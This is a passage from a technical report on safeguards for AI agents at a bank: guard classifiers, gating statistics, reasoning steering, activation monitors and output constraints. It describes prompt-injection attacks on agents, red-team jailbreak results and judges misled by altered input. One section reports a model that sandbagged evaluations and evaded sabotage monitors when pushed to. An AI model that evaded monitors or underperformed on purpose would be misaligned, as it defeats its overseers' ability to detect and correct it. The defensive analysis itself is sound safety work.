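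A guard may also be trained on rules that don't fit the application. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, which classifies harmful content, on violations of an agent's policy. On 60 hand-written tool calls, it missed 15% of violations and falsely blocked 9% of permitted calls. On tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to take over an agent through the data it reads, it missed 46% of violations and falsely blocked 10% of permitted calls. An email that reveals a customer's debts contains nothing violent or obscene, so a content filter is unlikely to flag it. The bank needs to test any guard on violations of its own rules.

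### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules on what Claude may and may not help with. In the original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked prompts and another checked answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of conversations.

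The second generation, which Cunningham and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reads each answer together with the prompt, because the same sentence can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. It works as a cascade, in which a cheap check decides whether to run an expensive one:

1. A linear probe scores the exchange while Claude writes.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. This happened for about 94.5% of traffic in a month-long trial.
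3. Otherwise the system passes the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.
4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the classifier's, and refuses if the total is too high.

Using the probe and the classifier together works better than using either alone, partly because they make different mistakes. According to Anthropic, the combination adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

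To compare four designs, the company asked red-teamers, who test a system by trying to break it, to find attack strategies that worked on eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of them at least half as well as an unguarded model would. Language models scored the answers.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
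|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear. The improvement in robustness is less certain because it depends on so few discovered vulnerabilities. If the final design were as weak as the oldest one, red-teamers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. If it were as weak as the cascade of two classifiers, that chance would be nearly 50%. The designs also protected different Claude models. Experts outside the paid programme did find strategies that worked across the questions against the cascade without a probe, though they needed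 substantial effort and automated tools.

These figures count whole attack strategies, not individual harmful answers, so none of them is a miss rate. The closest equivalent comes from about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of queries to 0.05%, if the older design's rate is taken from the newer paper's own comparison. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it starts from an earlier figure of 0.38%, which is only about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored real traffic but its decisions had no effect, so it can't show how users would have reacted to a refusal.

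Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how false blocks affect users. When a safety filter fired, the system passed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said that this would affect fewer than 5% of sessions, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, but users soon reported many false blocks. One was an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter, but no longer did two days later. Fable 5 has strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic chose to accept more false blocks so that the filter would miss less misuse. Sessions and queries aren't directly comparable, but 5% is a hundred times 0.05%, so a figure from one model's classifier may not apply to the next model's.

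### Rare violations and combined checks

When violations are rarer than in the earlier email example, false alerts swamp the real ones even at a false-block rate of 1%. Suppose the bank's assistants propose a million actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is a violation. The check misses 5% of violations and falsely blocks 1% of permitted actions:

real alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

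The check raises about 10,100 alerts a day, of which 95, or less than 1%, are real violations. This makes it hard for the employees who review them to stay attentive. Lowering the miss rate would barely change that share, since a check that missed nothing would still raise only 100 real alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

Verifying such a low rate also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank would need to run about 30,000 permitted actions through the check with no false blocks. A few hundred test examples are too few to distinguish a usable check from one that would overwhelm its reviewers.

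If any one check can block a request, adding checks increases false blocks. With four independent checks that each falsely block 2% of permitted requests, a permitted request has a 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, chance of passing all four, so together they block about 7.8%. If all four falsely blocked the same requests, the total would be only 2%, so the combined rate depends on how much their errors overlap.

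The opposite arrangement is a cascade like Anthropic's, in which the more compute-intensive classifier checks an exchange only if the probe scores it high enough. This reduces false blocks but adds misses, because the classifier can't catch a violation that the probe didn't escalate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold of their two-classifier cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

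### The best attainable trade-off

The limit on how far a gate can reduce both errors at once comes from Ray's single-author preprint of July 2026. The limit rests on a result that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, so the mathematics is less tentative than a reader might expect from such a paper.

For everything a gate can observe about a proposal, one can ask how much more often that observation occurs among violations than among permitted actions. This is the likelihood ratio. The best rule blocks the observations with the highest ratios first and continues until the miss rate is low enough. Suppose a judge sorts the bank's emails into three groups:

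| Judge's score | Share of violations | Share of permitted emails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 2% | 35 |
| Medium | 25% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

Blocking only the high group gives a miss rate of 30% and a false-block rate of 2%. Blocking the medium group as well lowers the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 20%. To reach a miss rate of 10%, the gate can block all the high emails and a random 80% of the medium ones, which gives a false-block rate of 16.4%. No rule that uses only these scores can achieve a lower false-block rate at that miss rate, because it would have to replace some of those blocks with blocks from a group where violations are relatively less common.

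If the bank also tells the judge whether each recipient is on the approved list, many permitted emails in the medium group become easy to recognise, which improves the trade-off. Ray's theorem guarantees only that more information doesn't make the best possible rule worse, and a particular judge may fail to use that information.

One of Ray's experiments used 123 pairs of identical tool calls with identical instructions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and the other came from a tool's output, which had none. A judge that saw only the call would rank the unauthorised one higher half the time, by chance. When the judge also saw the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters did so 96.7% of the time, one with 3 billion 56.1%, and one with 0.5 billion still only 50%.

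### Risk over many steps

The earlier sum for an attacker's twenty attempts is a special case of a more general formula. Let q be the share of proposed actions that are violations, β the miss rate and H the number of steps. The chance that a given step contains a violation and the gate misses it is qβ, so the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

Suppose an assistant takes 50 steps, 2% of its proposals are violations and the gate misses 5% of them. The chance that at least one violation gets through during the episode is about 4.9%. If an attacker controls the agent and every proposal is a violation, the chance rises to about 92%. To keep it at 1% in a 20-step episode under the attacker's control, the gate would need a miss rate of about 0.05%, far below the miss rates measured in tests of guard models.

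The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that q and β stay constant. If misses come in clusters, for example because the judge misunderstands one customer's letter and makes the same mistake at every step, the formula overstates the risk of at least one miss. If the agent responds to a block by proposing more violations, q goes up and the formula understates the risk.

### Calibrating a threshold

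Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee on misses, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The bank collects n examples of violations and has the judge score them. If it wants the risk of an unsafe episode to be at most δ over H steps, it takes

k = (n + 1) × δ ÷ H, rounded down

and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score. With 99 violations, one step and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation. A new violation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the gate misses it only if it lands in one of the five lowest. The expected miss rate is therefore at most 5%.

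If k is zero, no threshold can support the guarantee and the gate has to block everything. A 5% target for a single step requires a bank of at least 19 violations. For a 20-step episode, the 5% is divided by the number of steps, H, so the target for each step is 0.25% and the bank needs at least 399 violations. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids this division but requires a collection of complete episodes that resemble future ones.

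The main assumption is that a future violation is "equally likely to take any place", which statisticians call exchangeability. Future violations must behave as if they came from the same pool as the calibration examples, in random order. If the bank's staff invented those examples, or if fraudsters change their methods next month, the guarantee doesn't hold. The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so the bank's own threshold may do worse, and it doesn't limit false blocks.

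Altered input can also mislead a judge. Ray changed the text that eleven judges read without changing the underlying violation, and the miss rates of eight judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at any step, Ray's upper limit on the risk of an unsafe episode rises from δ to δ + Hη, where H is the number of steps. With ten steps and an η of 10 percentage points, the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

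Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, made up of 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The judges ranged from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to commercial systems such as Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Their AUCs ran from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models weren't consistently better. At a 5% risk target, the calibrated threshold for every judge blocked everything, mainly because the test had too few attackers' goals. A 5% target requires at least 19, but Ray split the 35 in half, leaving fewer than 19 in each half.

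Looser targets gave more informative results. At a 10% target, the judge built on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but falsely blocked 78% of permitted tasks. With so few examples, the threshold had to be set at the lowest score of any violation in the calibration half, and most permitted tasks scored higher. At a 20% target, the measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the margin of error reached 26.4%, so the data couldn't confirm that the target was met. On the 60 hand-written tool calls, where violations were easier to recognise, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and falsely blocked only 3% of permitted calls.

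### What changes when the gate is live

All these tests use a fixed list of proposals, and the judge's answers have no effect on what follows. In real use, a blocked agent reacts in ways that lead to new proposals that weren't on the list.

Ray proves that records of ungated runs cannot show how an agent will react when a gate blocks it. For example, two agents might each make a first proposal that is sometimes a violation and, if the gate allows it, a second that is always harmless. If the gate blocks the first proposal, one agent stops safely and the other makes a new proposal that may be a violation. Without a gate, the two agents behave identically and a judge gives them identical scores, so the bank cannot tell from the ungated records which agent it has. But a gate that must never miss a violation has to block twice as often with the agent that tries again as with the one that stops.

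Ray tested the gate on a small agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in 949 AgentDojo episodes with hidden instructions in the data. The gate scored each tool call before it ran and dropped any that scored at or above the threshold. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.5.

| Setting | Episodes | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Calls stopped | Task success, without and with the gate |
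|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12, 0 | 91% | 38.2%, 37.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 105 | 25, 3 | 60% | 21.9%, 16.2% |
| Travel | 140 | 8, 1 | 62% | 10.7%, 6.4% |
| Office work | 560 | 0, 0 | 85% | 26.4%, 16.3% |
| All | 949 | 45, 4 | 78% | 25.4%, 18.0% |

The gate stopped most attacks by stopping 78% of all calls. In office work, no attack succeeded even without the gate, so it only did harm there. In banking, the gate stopped 91% of calls, yet task success hardly fell, which is harder to explain. The agent may have repeated many of the stopped calls, which would inflate that percentage. The agent was also weak even without the gate, which could reduce a stronger agent's task success by more.

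A 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.7 was much less disruptive. It stopped 12% of calls, and task success was 24.3%. But successful attacks fell only from 45 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

For Slack, the judges' scores on the fixed list poorly predicted their performance in live runs. On the fixed list, the 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.44, below the 0.5 expected by chance, while Gemma-2-9B had 0.84. In live runs, the small judge cut successful attacks from 25 to 3, while Gemma let through between 20 and 28 across three thresholds. The threshold explains part of this reversal, since Gemma stopped at most 3% of calls and the small judge stopped 60%. The fixed list also contained only five Slack attacks, and on it the judges scored instructions rather than the actual tool calls.

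Ray then repeated 389 episodes with and without the gate and compared the results episode by episode. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as evidence that blocking pushed the agent onto a different path. Some of them may be noise, because 45 attacks on the ungated agent succeeded in these settings in one run and 38 in the other, although nothing had changed. Running the ungated agent twice on the same episodes would show how much of the difference comes from the gate.

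If blocking a proposal changes what the agent proposes next, a single threshold is no longer the best gate. Ray works out a two-step example in which the agent makes a second proposal whenever the gate blocks the first. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high and 2% if it was low. With the risk of an unsafe episode held at 5%, a gate with one fixed threshold blocks an average of 1.14 permitted proposals per episode, while a gate that also uses the first score when judging the second proposal blocks 0.55. The bank's gate should account for what it has already blocked in a conversation.

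## Controlling the model's reasoning

The classifiers and judges described so far mostly examine a prompt, an answer or a proposed action. Software can also intervene while the model is still reasoning. It can add text to the chain of thought, let a second model steer the reasoning, score each step, or read the model's activations. A bank's choice among these methods depends on how much of the reasoning its supplier lets it see.

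### What a customer can see

OpenAI doesn't show customers the raw chain of thought of the models it hosts. According to *Reasoning models*, its developer guide written for GPT-5.5, customers pay for the reasoning tokens and can see how many there were, but they can read only a summary, which they must request. Vercel, whose gateway connects developers to many suppliers' models, describes the same summary option on a page whose example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026.

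Anthropic similarly leaves the reasoning text out of responses from Claude 5 and later models unless the customer asks for a summary. Even then, the customer never receives the raw text, according to maju-tech's *LLM Reasoning Modes (2/6)* (2026), a developer's blog post. A bank considering Google's Gemini or another hosted model should find out whether it would receive the raw reasoning, a summary or neither before it designs a check around the reasoning.

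The bank's software may still handle the reasoning without being able to read it. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes how suppliers send an encrypted copy to the customer's application, which returns it with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning. Anthropic's *Migration guide* tells developers to return this copy unchanged.

A reasoning summary is a poor basis for a gate because it may omit the sentence that matters, and sometimes it doesn't arrive. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply on the company's behalf confirmed that summaries from the older o3 model could be missing, particularly when a request included tools, as an agent's requests normally do. The reply added that OpenAI had improved the process for its GPT-5 models, but any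 gate that relies on summaries still needs a rule for missing ones.

A wrapper, gateway or other third-party product in front of a hosted model can't insert text partway through the reasoning, judge its individual steps or read the model's activations. It can set the reasoning effort, read a summary of the reasoning if the supplier provides one, and check the answer and the tool calls. A bank that needs more control has to rely on the supplier's own monitors or run a model with published weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, on its own servers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how the server can return the model's raw reasoning.

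### Inserting text into the chain of thought

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own chain of thought. If the software pauses the model, adds a sentence and lets it continue, that sentence influences what follows in the same way as the model's own words. The bank could insert "Before I draft this email, I need to check that the recipient is on the approved list."

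*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) presents this as a general method. A specialist or another model can write the text, and the software can insert it at any point without retraining the reasoning model. The paper also finds that the model gives the inserted words more attention (weight in computing later tokens) than it gives instructions in the prompt. This shows that the words influence the model, but it can still disregard them.

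*ThinkPilot* (2025) automates the search for good text to place before a model's reasoning. In one test, a judge compares the reasoning with and without the added text. If the aim was to make the model end with a conclusion, the new version must contain a clear summarising statement that the old one lacked. A test like this measures whether the reasoning changed as intended, but not whether a model that writes "I have checked the recipient" has consulted the list.

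The most drastic insertion is a marker, only a few characters long, that indicates the reasoning is finished, so the model goes straight to its answer. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from 76% to 30% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

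### A second model that steers

The same sentence won't suit every moment, so a controller, which is a second and usually smaller model, can read the reasoning as it develops and choose what to insert. Xia and colleagues call their system ACTS. Its controller has 4 billion parameters, and the reasoning model's weights stay fixed. The two take turns:

1. The reasoning model writes a step, which ends at a paragraph break.
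2. The controller reads the reasoning so far and the share of the token budget that remains.
3. It picks one of seven strategies: understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarise or conclude.
4. It writes a short phrase to start the next step, such as "Wait, let me verify" for "check".

The researchers trained the controller on 7,500 mathematics problems that another model had already solved. A language model labelled the strategy behind each step of those solutions, and the controller first learned to imitate the labels. It then learned by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the controller and the reasoning model made eight attempts, and training made the controller's choices more likely if the attempt scored above the group's average. The score was

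correct answer: 1 − 0.5 × share of the budget overspent

wrong answer: −0.5 × share of the budget overspent or left unused

Deviations of up to 10% from the token budget carried no penalty. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer after 1,400 tokens would score 0.8, and a wrong answer after 600 would score −0.2. The penalty for underspending is there because a controller could otherwise avoid losing points by giving up early on hard problems.

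Three months later, *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no budget and no labelled examples. Its controller, also with 4 billion parameters, can let the reasoning continue or insert one of three fixed sentences, which call for a more concise derivation, the shortest route to the answer, or a conclusion. A wrong answer scores −1 whatever its length, while a correct one scores 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being short compared with the other correct attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they score 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

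Both teams tested their controllers on Qwen3-8B, which neither had used in training. Each cell gives the accuracy without and with the controller, followed by the change in token count.

| Test | ACTS, in its own paper | MetaCtrl, in its own paper | ACTS, rerun by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.2%, 95.2%; −37% | 92.2%, 94.0%; −53% | 92.2%, 90.2%; −44% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.0%, 73.3%; −25% | 63.3%, 66.7%; −29% | 63.3%, 46.7%; −41% |
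| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 67.7%, 66.5%; −27% | 59.9%, 64.0%; −55% | 59.9%, 58.0%; −45% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 58.8%, 58.6%; −31% | 52.5%, 57.1%; −63% | 52.5%, 57.6%; −46% |

Both controllers save many tokens with little or no loss of accuracy on this model. MetaCtrl looks better in the direct comparison, which is not entirely fair to ACTS. Wen and colleagues chose ACTS's token budgets themselves. They set 5,000 tokens for AIME problems on which the model alone used about 12,000, and a tight budget reduces accuracy. They also always used the reasoning model's most likely next token, whereas the ACTS paper sampled at random among likely ones. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so MetaCtrl's gain there is one more correct answer.

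The gains also vary between models. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ACTS raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 51.3% to 60.0% but lowered it on MATH-500 from 92.6% to 85.2%. With a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, MetaCtrl used 46% fewer tokens and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 62.3% without it. Fewer tokens don't always mean less computation. Xia and colleagues estimate that ACTS needs about 74% of the usual computation with reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but 99% with one of 1.5 billion, because the controller is then larger than the model it steers.

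Training a controller for this task matters more than its general ability. Wen and colleagues gave the same four options to much more capable models without training them. With GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, as the controller, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.2% to 76.4%, while with MetaCtrl it rose to 88.0%. GPT-5.6-Luna often shortened the reasoning on difficult problems. MetaCtrl's controller did the same before training, asking for a more concise derivation in 87% of its turns on the hardest MATH-500 problems. After training, it chose "continue" in 77% of its turns on those problems.

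Both papers report accuracy and computation used on problems with known answers, but neither tested whether a steered model breaks fewer rules or resists prompt injection better. Rewarding brevity could be harmful in a bank, because a controller trained on mathematics problems was never penalized for skipping a check on the recipient and may treat such a check as redundant. The bank could train its own controller and penalize rule violations in the score, but it would need many realistic cases with known correct outcomes.

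### Scoring each step

A step verifier reads the problem, the reasoning so far and the newest step, and scores whether that step is sound. If the score is too low, the software can discard the step and have the model write another, or pass the case to an employee. In principle, this catches an error before the model builds on it. Suppose a customer sent $700 today, but the model writes "the customer sent $700 yesterday, so today's total is zero." A verifier with access to the customer's records could reject that step before the model proposes another transfer.

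Wen and colleagues describe two systems, SpecReason and Speculative Thinking, in which a stronger model verifies, corrects or guides the reasoning of a weaker one. In a third, CGI, an evaluator assesses whether the reasoning so far is rational and complete, and a person or a language model then supplies feedback. Wen and colleagues object that the outside model ends up solving part of the problem. A bank would therefore pay for two capable models, and if it trusts the stronger one's judgement more, it could give that model the task directly.

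False rejections become more likely as a chain of reasoning gets longer, just as they do when more independent checks are applied to one request. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a chain of 20 sound steps has about a 33% chance of at least one false rejection. Each rejection adds delay, and the replacement step may be worse than the original.

Pausing to check slows generation even when the check is simple. DEER, another method that Xia and colleagues tested, pauses at transitions in the reasoning, has the model produce a trial answer, and stops if the model is confident in it. This roughly halved the amount of text the system could generate per second. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.6% to 77.8% with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only from 97.2% to 95.6% with Qwen3-8B. A model's confidence in its answer is therefore an unreliable substitute for verification,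 at least in smaller models.

Step verifiers are well suited to mathematics because most steps are either right or wrong. A step like "she probably wants me to write to her landlord too" can't be marked that way, and a model can reason soundly at every step and still write an email that the policy forbids. For the bank, step verification is most promising for calculations and statements about records, though ordinary code can often check these with less compute.

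### Reading the model's activations

Activation monitors don't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic's linear probes, described earlier, are one example, but a probe yields only a score. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software an operator needs to stop anything based on such a score. Its framework, LMSM, borrows its design from the Linux operating system, where a fixed set of checkpoints calls whichever security module the administrator has installed.

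LMSM runs inside the serving engine, so the bank has to host the model. It works as follows:

1. The operator installs one or more detectors and writes rules, such as "refuse if this probe's score exceeds 2". The policy selects which rules apply and when LMSM evaluates them.
2. As the model generates each token, LMSM copies the activations that the rules need and files the resulting evidence under the request it belongs to.
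3. At the times set by the policy, LMSM compares the evidence with the rules. Any one rule can refuse the request or end the output, and no rule can overturn another's refusal.
4. A release gate holds the whole response until generation ends. It then releases the response or replaces it with a fixed refusal. If a required observation or evaluation did not take place, the gate refuses, so LMSM fails closed.

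A detector can be a probe that the operator trains, or a published tool that breaks activations into many thousands of features, many of which respond to one concept each. One policy in the paper reads only 15 of 163,840 features, so it needs little computation. Published tools can also support rules that a model's safety training doesn't cover. The paper includes rules against requests for the text of books and songs, and each rule fired on 92 to 96% of requests for the kind of text it covers.

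For the main test, they trained probes on Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. One version of the policy evaluates its rules once, after 64 tokens, when the model is normally still reasoning, and the other evaluates them after every token. Llama Guard 3 classified the released responses as harmful or not.

| Policy | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Refusals of safe prompts, XSTest |
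|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 43.2% | 0.8% |
| One evaluation, after 64 tokens | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| Evaluation after every token | 5.5% | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The reduction in harmful responses is large, but its size depends on the judge. HarmBench's classifier rated 50.1% of responses harmful without the policy and 8.4% with a single evaluation. The probes' training data included examples from WildJailbreak, though not the test prompts, so the HarmBench result is the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. The single evaluation intervened on 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests.

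Evaluating more often did not improve every result. The version that checked every token typically stopped a response after 14 tokens, and acting on so little evidence may explain its additional false refusals. The version that evaluates only once, at token 64, cannot catch problems that appear later. The operator chooses in advance whether to release or refuse answers that end before that token.

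Zhang and colleagues also compared the single evaluation with a filter that runs Llama Guard 3 on the finished response. This time they used a different guard, WildGuard, to judge both. On HarmBench, 3.3% of the responses the filter released were harmful, compared with 1.7% for LMSM and 0.5% for the two together. The combination refused 3.3% of safe prompts, barely more than LMSM alone. The two checks evidently miss different harmful responses, so a bank that hosts its own model has good reason to run both.

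With LMSM running, the serving engine generated text at no less than 96% of its normal speed, and at about 99% on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Simpler ways of connecting a detector to the engine kept only 17 to 85% of that speed.

LMSM must record evidence under the right request, because a serving engine processes many users' requests together and moves them around as others finish. The researchers deliberately recorded evidence by position instead and stopped clearing it between requests. In the version that evaluates every token, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed, and 878 responses that LMSM would have refused went out. With the correct method restored, they found no mix-ups in 37,488 requests. The detectors were the same in both cases, so a bank can't judge such a system by testing its detectors alone.

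LMSM leaves several of the bank's problems open. The tests used single requests without earlier conversation, retrieved documents or tool results, so they did not cover cases such as a landlord's letter with a hidden instruction. They also did not measure resistance to attackers who adapt to a particular detector. And no probe can detect a fact that the model never received, such as a customer's revocation made with a button.

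### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

An employee, judge or step verifier that reads the chain of thought relies on it to reflect how the model reaches its answer. The text affects the answer because the model uses it as input when generating later tokens. But the computation behind each token takes place in the activations, and the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

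The experiment that skips the reasoning gives some idea of how much a model needs it. Qwen3-8B solved 97.2% of the MATH-500 problems with reasoning and 86.0% without it, while on the much harder AIME problems its accuracy fell by more than half. The model did some of the reasoning in its answers instead, which still averaged about 1,100 tokens on MATH-500. Even so, the contrast suggests that the chain of thought is most useful to a monitor when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. This is of little help to the bank, because sending an email to the wrong address takes hardly any reasoning.

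Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's own tests have since supported that warning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

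The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most output lengths. OpenAI also measures controllability, or how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that controllability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra and calls this an improvement. The rise is bad for monitoring, because a chain of thought that the model can control is weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Forkast links the less legible reasoning to an architecture called recurrent depth, but OpenAI's overview does not give this explanation.

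OpenAI gives several reasons not to be alarmed. The evasion occurred largely in tests that instructed the model to evade, and the company found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

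*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of these claims, including the one about hidden messages, are unjustified and that some apparent improvements in behaviour may be warning signs. If the monitor in the simulation relied on the chain of thought, for example, fewer flags could mean that the model behaved better or merely that it wrote less down. Evidence from actions alone, such as which files the model changed, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

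OpenAI's broader reply is that its main protection is alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, and that monitoring is an additional layer for misbehaviour that it manages to detect. OpenAI has added monitoring to every use of Astra with tools outside the company, and it accepts that it needs ways of auditing a model that go beyond the chain of thought. The reply is convincing for the bank's cap and revocation rules, since a gate on the transfer works the same way whatever the model writes. It is less convincing for harm that no single action reveals, such as an assistant doing a fraud review badly on purpose, where the written reasoning may have been the best evidence available.

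## Checking answers against formats, sources and written rules

The bank can check the model's answer regardless of how much of the model's reasoning it can see. The weakest checks guarantee only that the answer has the required form, stronger ones compare it with a source document, and the strongest prove that it follows from written rules.

### Constrained decoding

Software that processes a model's output usually needs that output in a fixed format. A payment form may require an amount written as a number and a recipient from a list. Developers can write such requirements as a schema, often for JSON, a common text format for structured data. Constrained decoding prevents the model from producing text that breaks the schema.

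*JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark for such tools, sets out the procedure as a loop:

1. The software records how far the output has got in the schema, for example to the start of the amount.
2. It computes a mask, which marks every token in the model's vocabulary as allowed or disallowed at that point.
3. It applies the mask to the model's scores, so that disallowed tokens have no chance of selection.
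4. It picks the next token from the rest and starts again, until the output is complete.

Suppose the model is about to write an amount and gives a quotation mark a probability of 60%, a dollar sign 10%, "7" 20% and "4" 10%. A schema that requires a number rules out the first two, and the probabilities of the other two rise in proportion, to 67% for "7" and 33% for "4". The model still gives "7" the higher probability, even if the right amount starts with a 4.

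The mask changes at every step, but the software can compute it quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the software can convert the schema into a finite-state machine, which is a set of positions with rules for moving between them. The software works out the allowed tokens for each position in advance, then looks them up at each step.

Microsoft's *AI Controller Interface* is an early design for running such constraints inside the serving engine. A developer uploads a small program, called a controller, which the engine runs before, during and after generating each token. Before each token, the controller can stop the output or split it into parallel versions. During generation, it can disallow tokens by setting their scores to negative infinity, or go back and replace earlier text. Afterwards, it updates its records. The controller runs on the CPU while the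 GPU runs the model, so it adds little delay.

In Microsoft's example, the model must multiply 122.3 by 140.4 and give an answer that matches a pattern for numbers. The correct answer is 17,170.92, but the pattern would also accept a wrong answer such as 5. A format rule can itself contain mistakes, and this one would accept a lone decimal point and reject a plain 0.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with and without constrained decoding. Four broke the schema in one to three of 14 tasks without constraints, and none did with them. The constraints also improved some content, because models that had written prices as text now wrote them as correct numbers. But output that fit the schema could still have missing or meaningless content. On a task that required both a web search and an email,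 the smallest model requested only the search, which the schema allowed. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the scoring checked only that the email had a body.

Format constraints can also make a capable model less accurate. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a 405-billion-parameter model got 92.5% of its first attempts right when it wrote JSON freely and 35.0% when the software enforced the format. It recovered to 100% after rounds of repair. Letting the model reason freely and constraining only its final output should reduce this risk.

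For the bank, the most useful constraint is a closed list of approved recipients in the schema. The model can't output any other recipient, though it can still pick the wrong one from the list.

### Checking claims against a source

Software can check an answer's content by splitting the answer into claims and comparing each one with a document the bank trusts. Ordinary code can confirm that a quotation appears in the document, but a language model or a person has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim.

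Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models support medical claims with quotations in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave fourteen models 222 synthetic questions with relevant sections of four clinical guidelines, and told the models to back every claim with an exact quotation. Code checked the quotations against the guidelines, allowing small differences in formatting, and a language model judged whether they supported every point of the claim. If they supported only part of it, the language model searched the same sections for better evidence.

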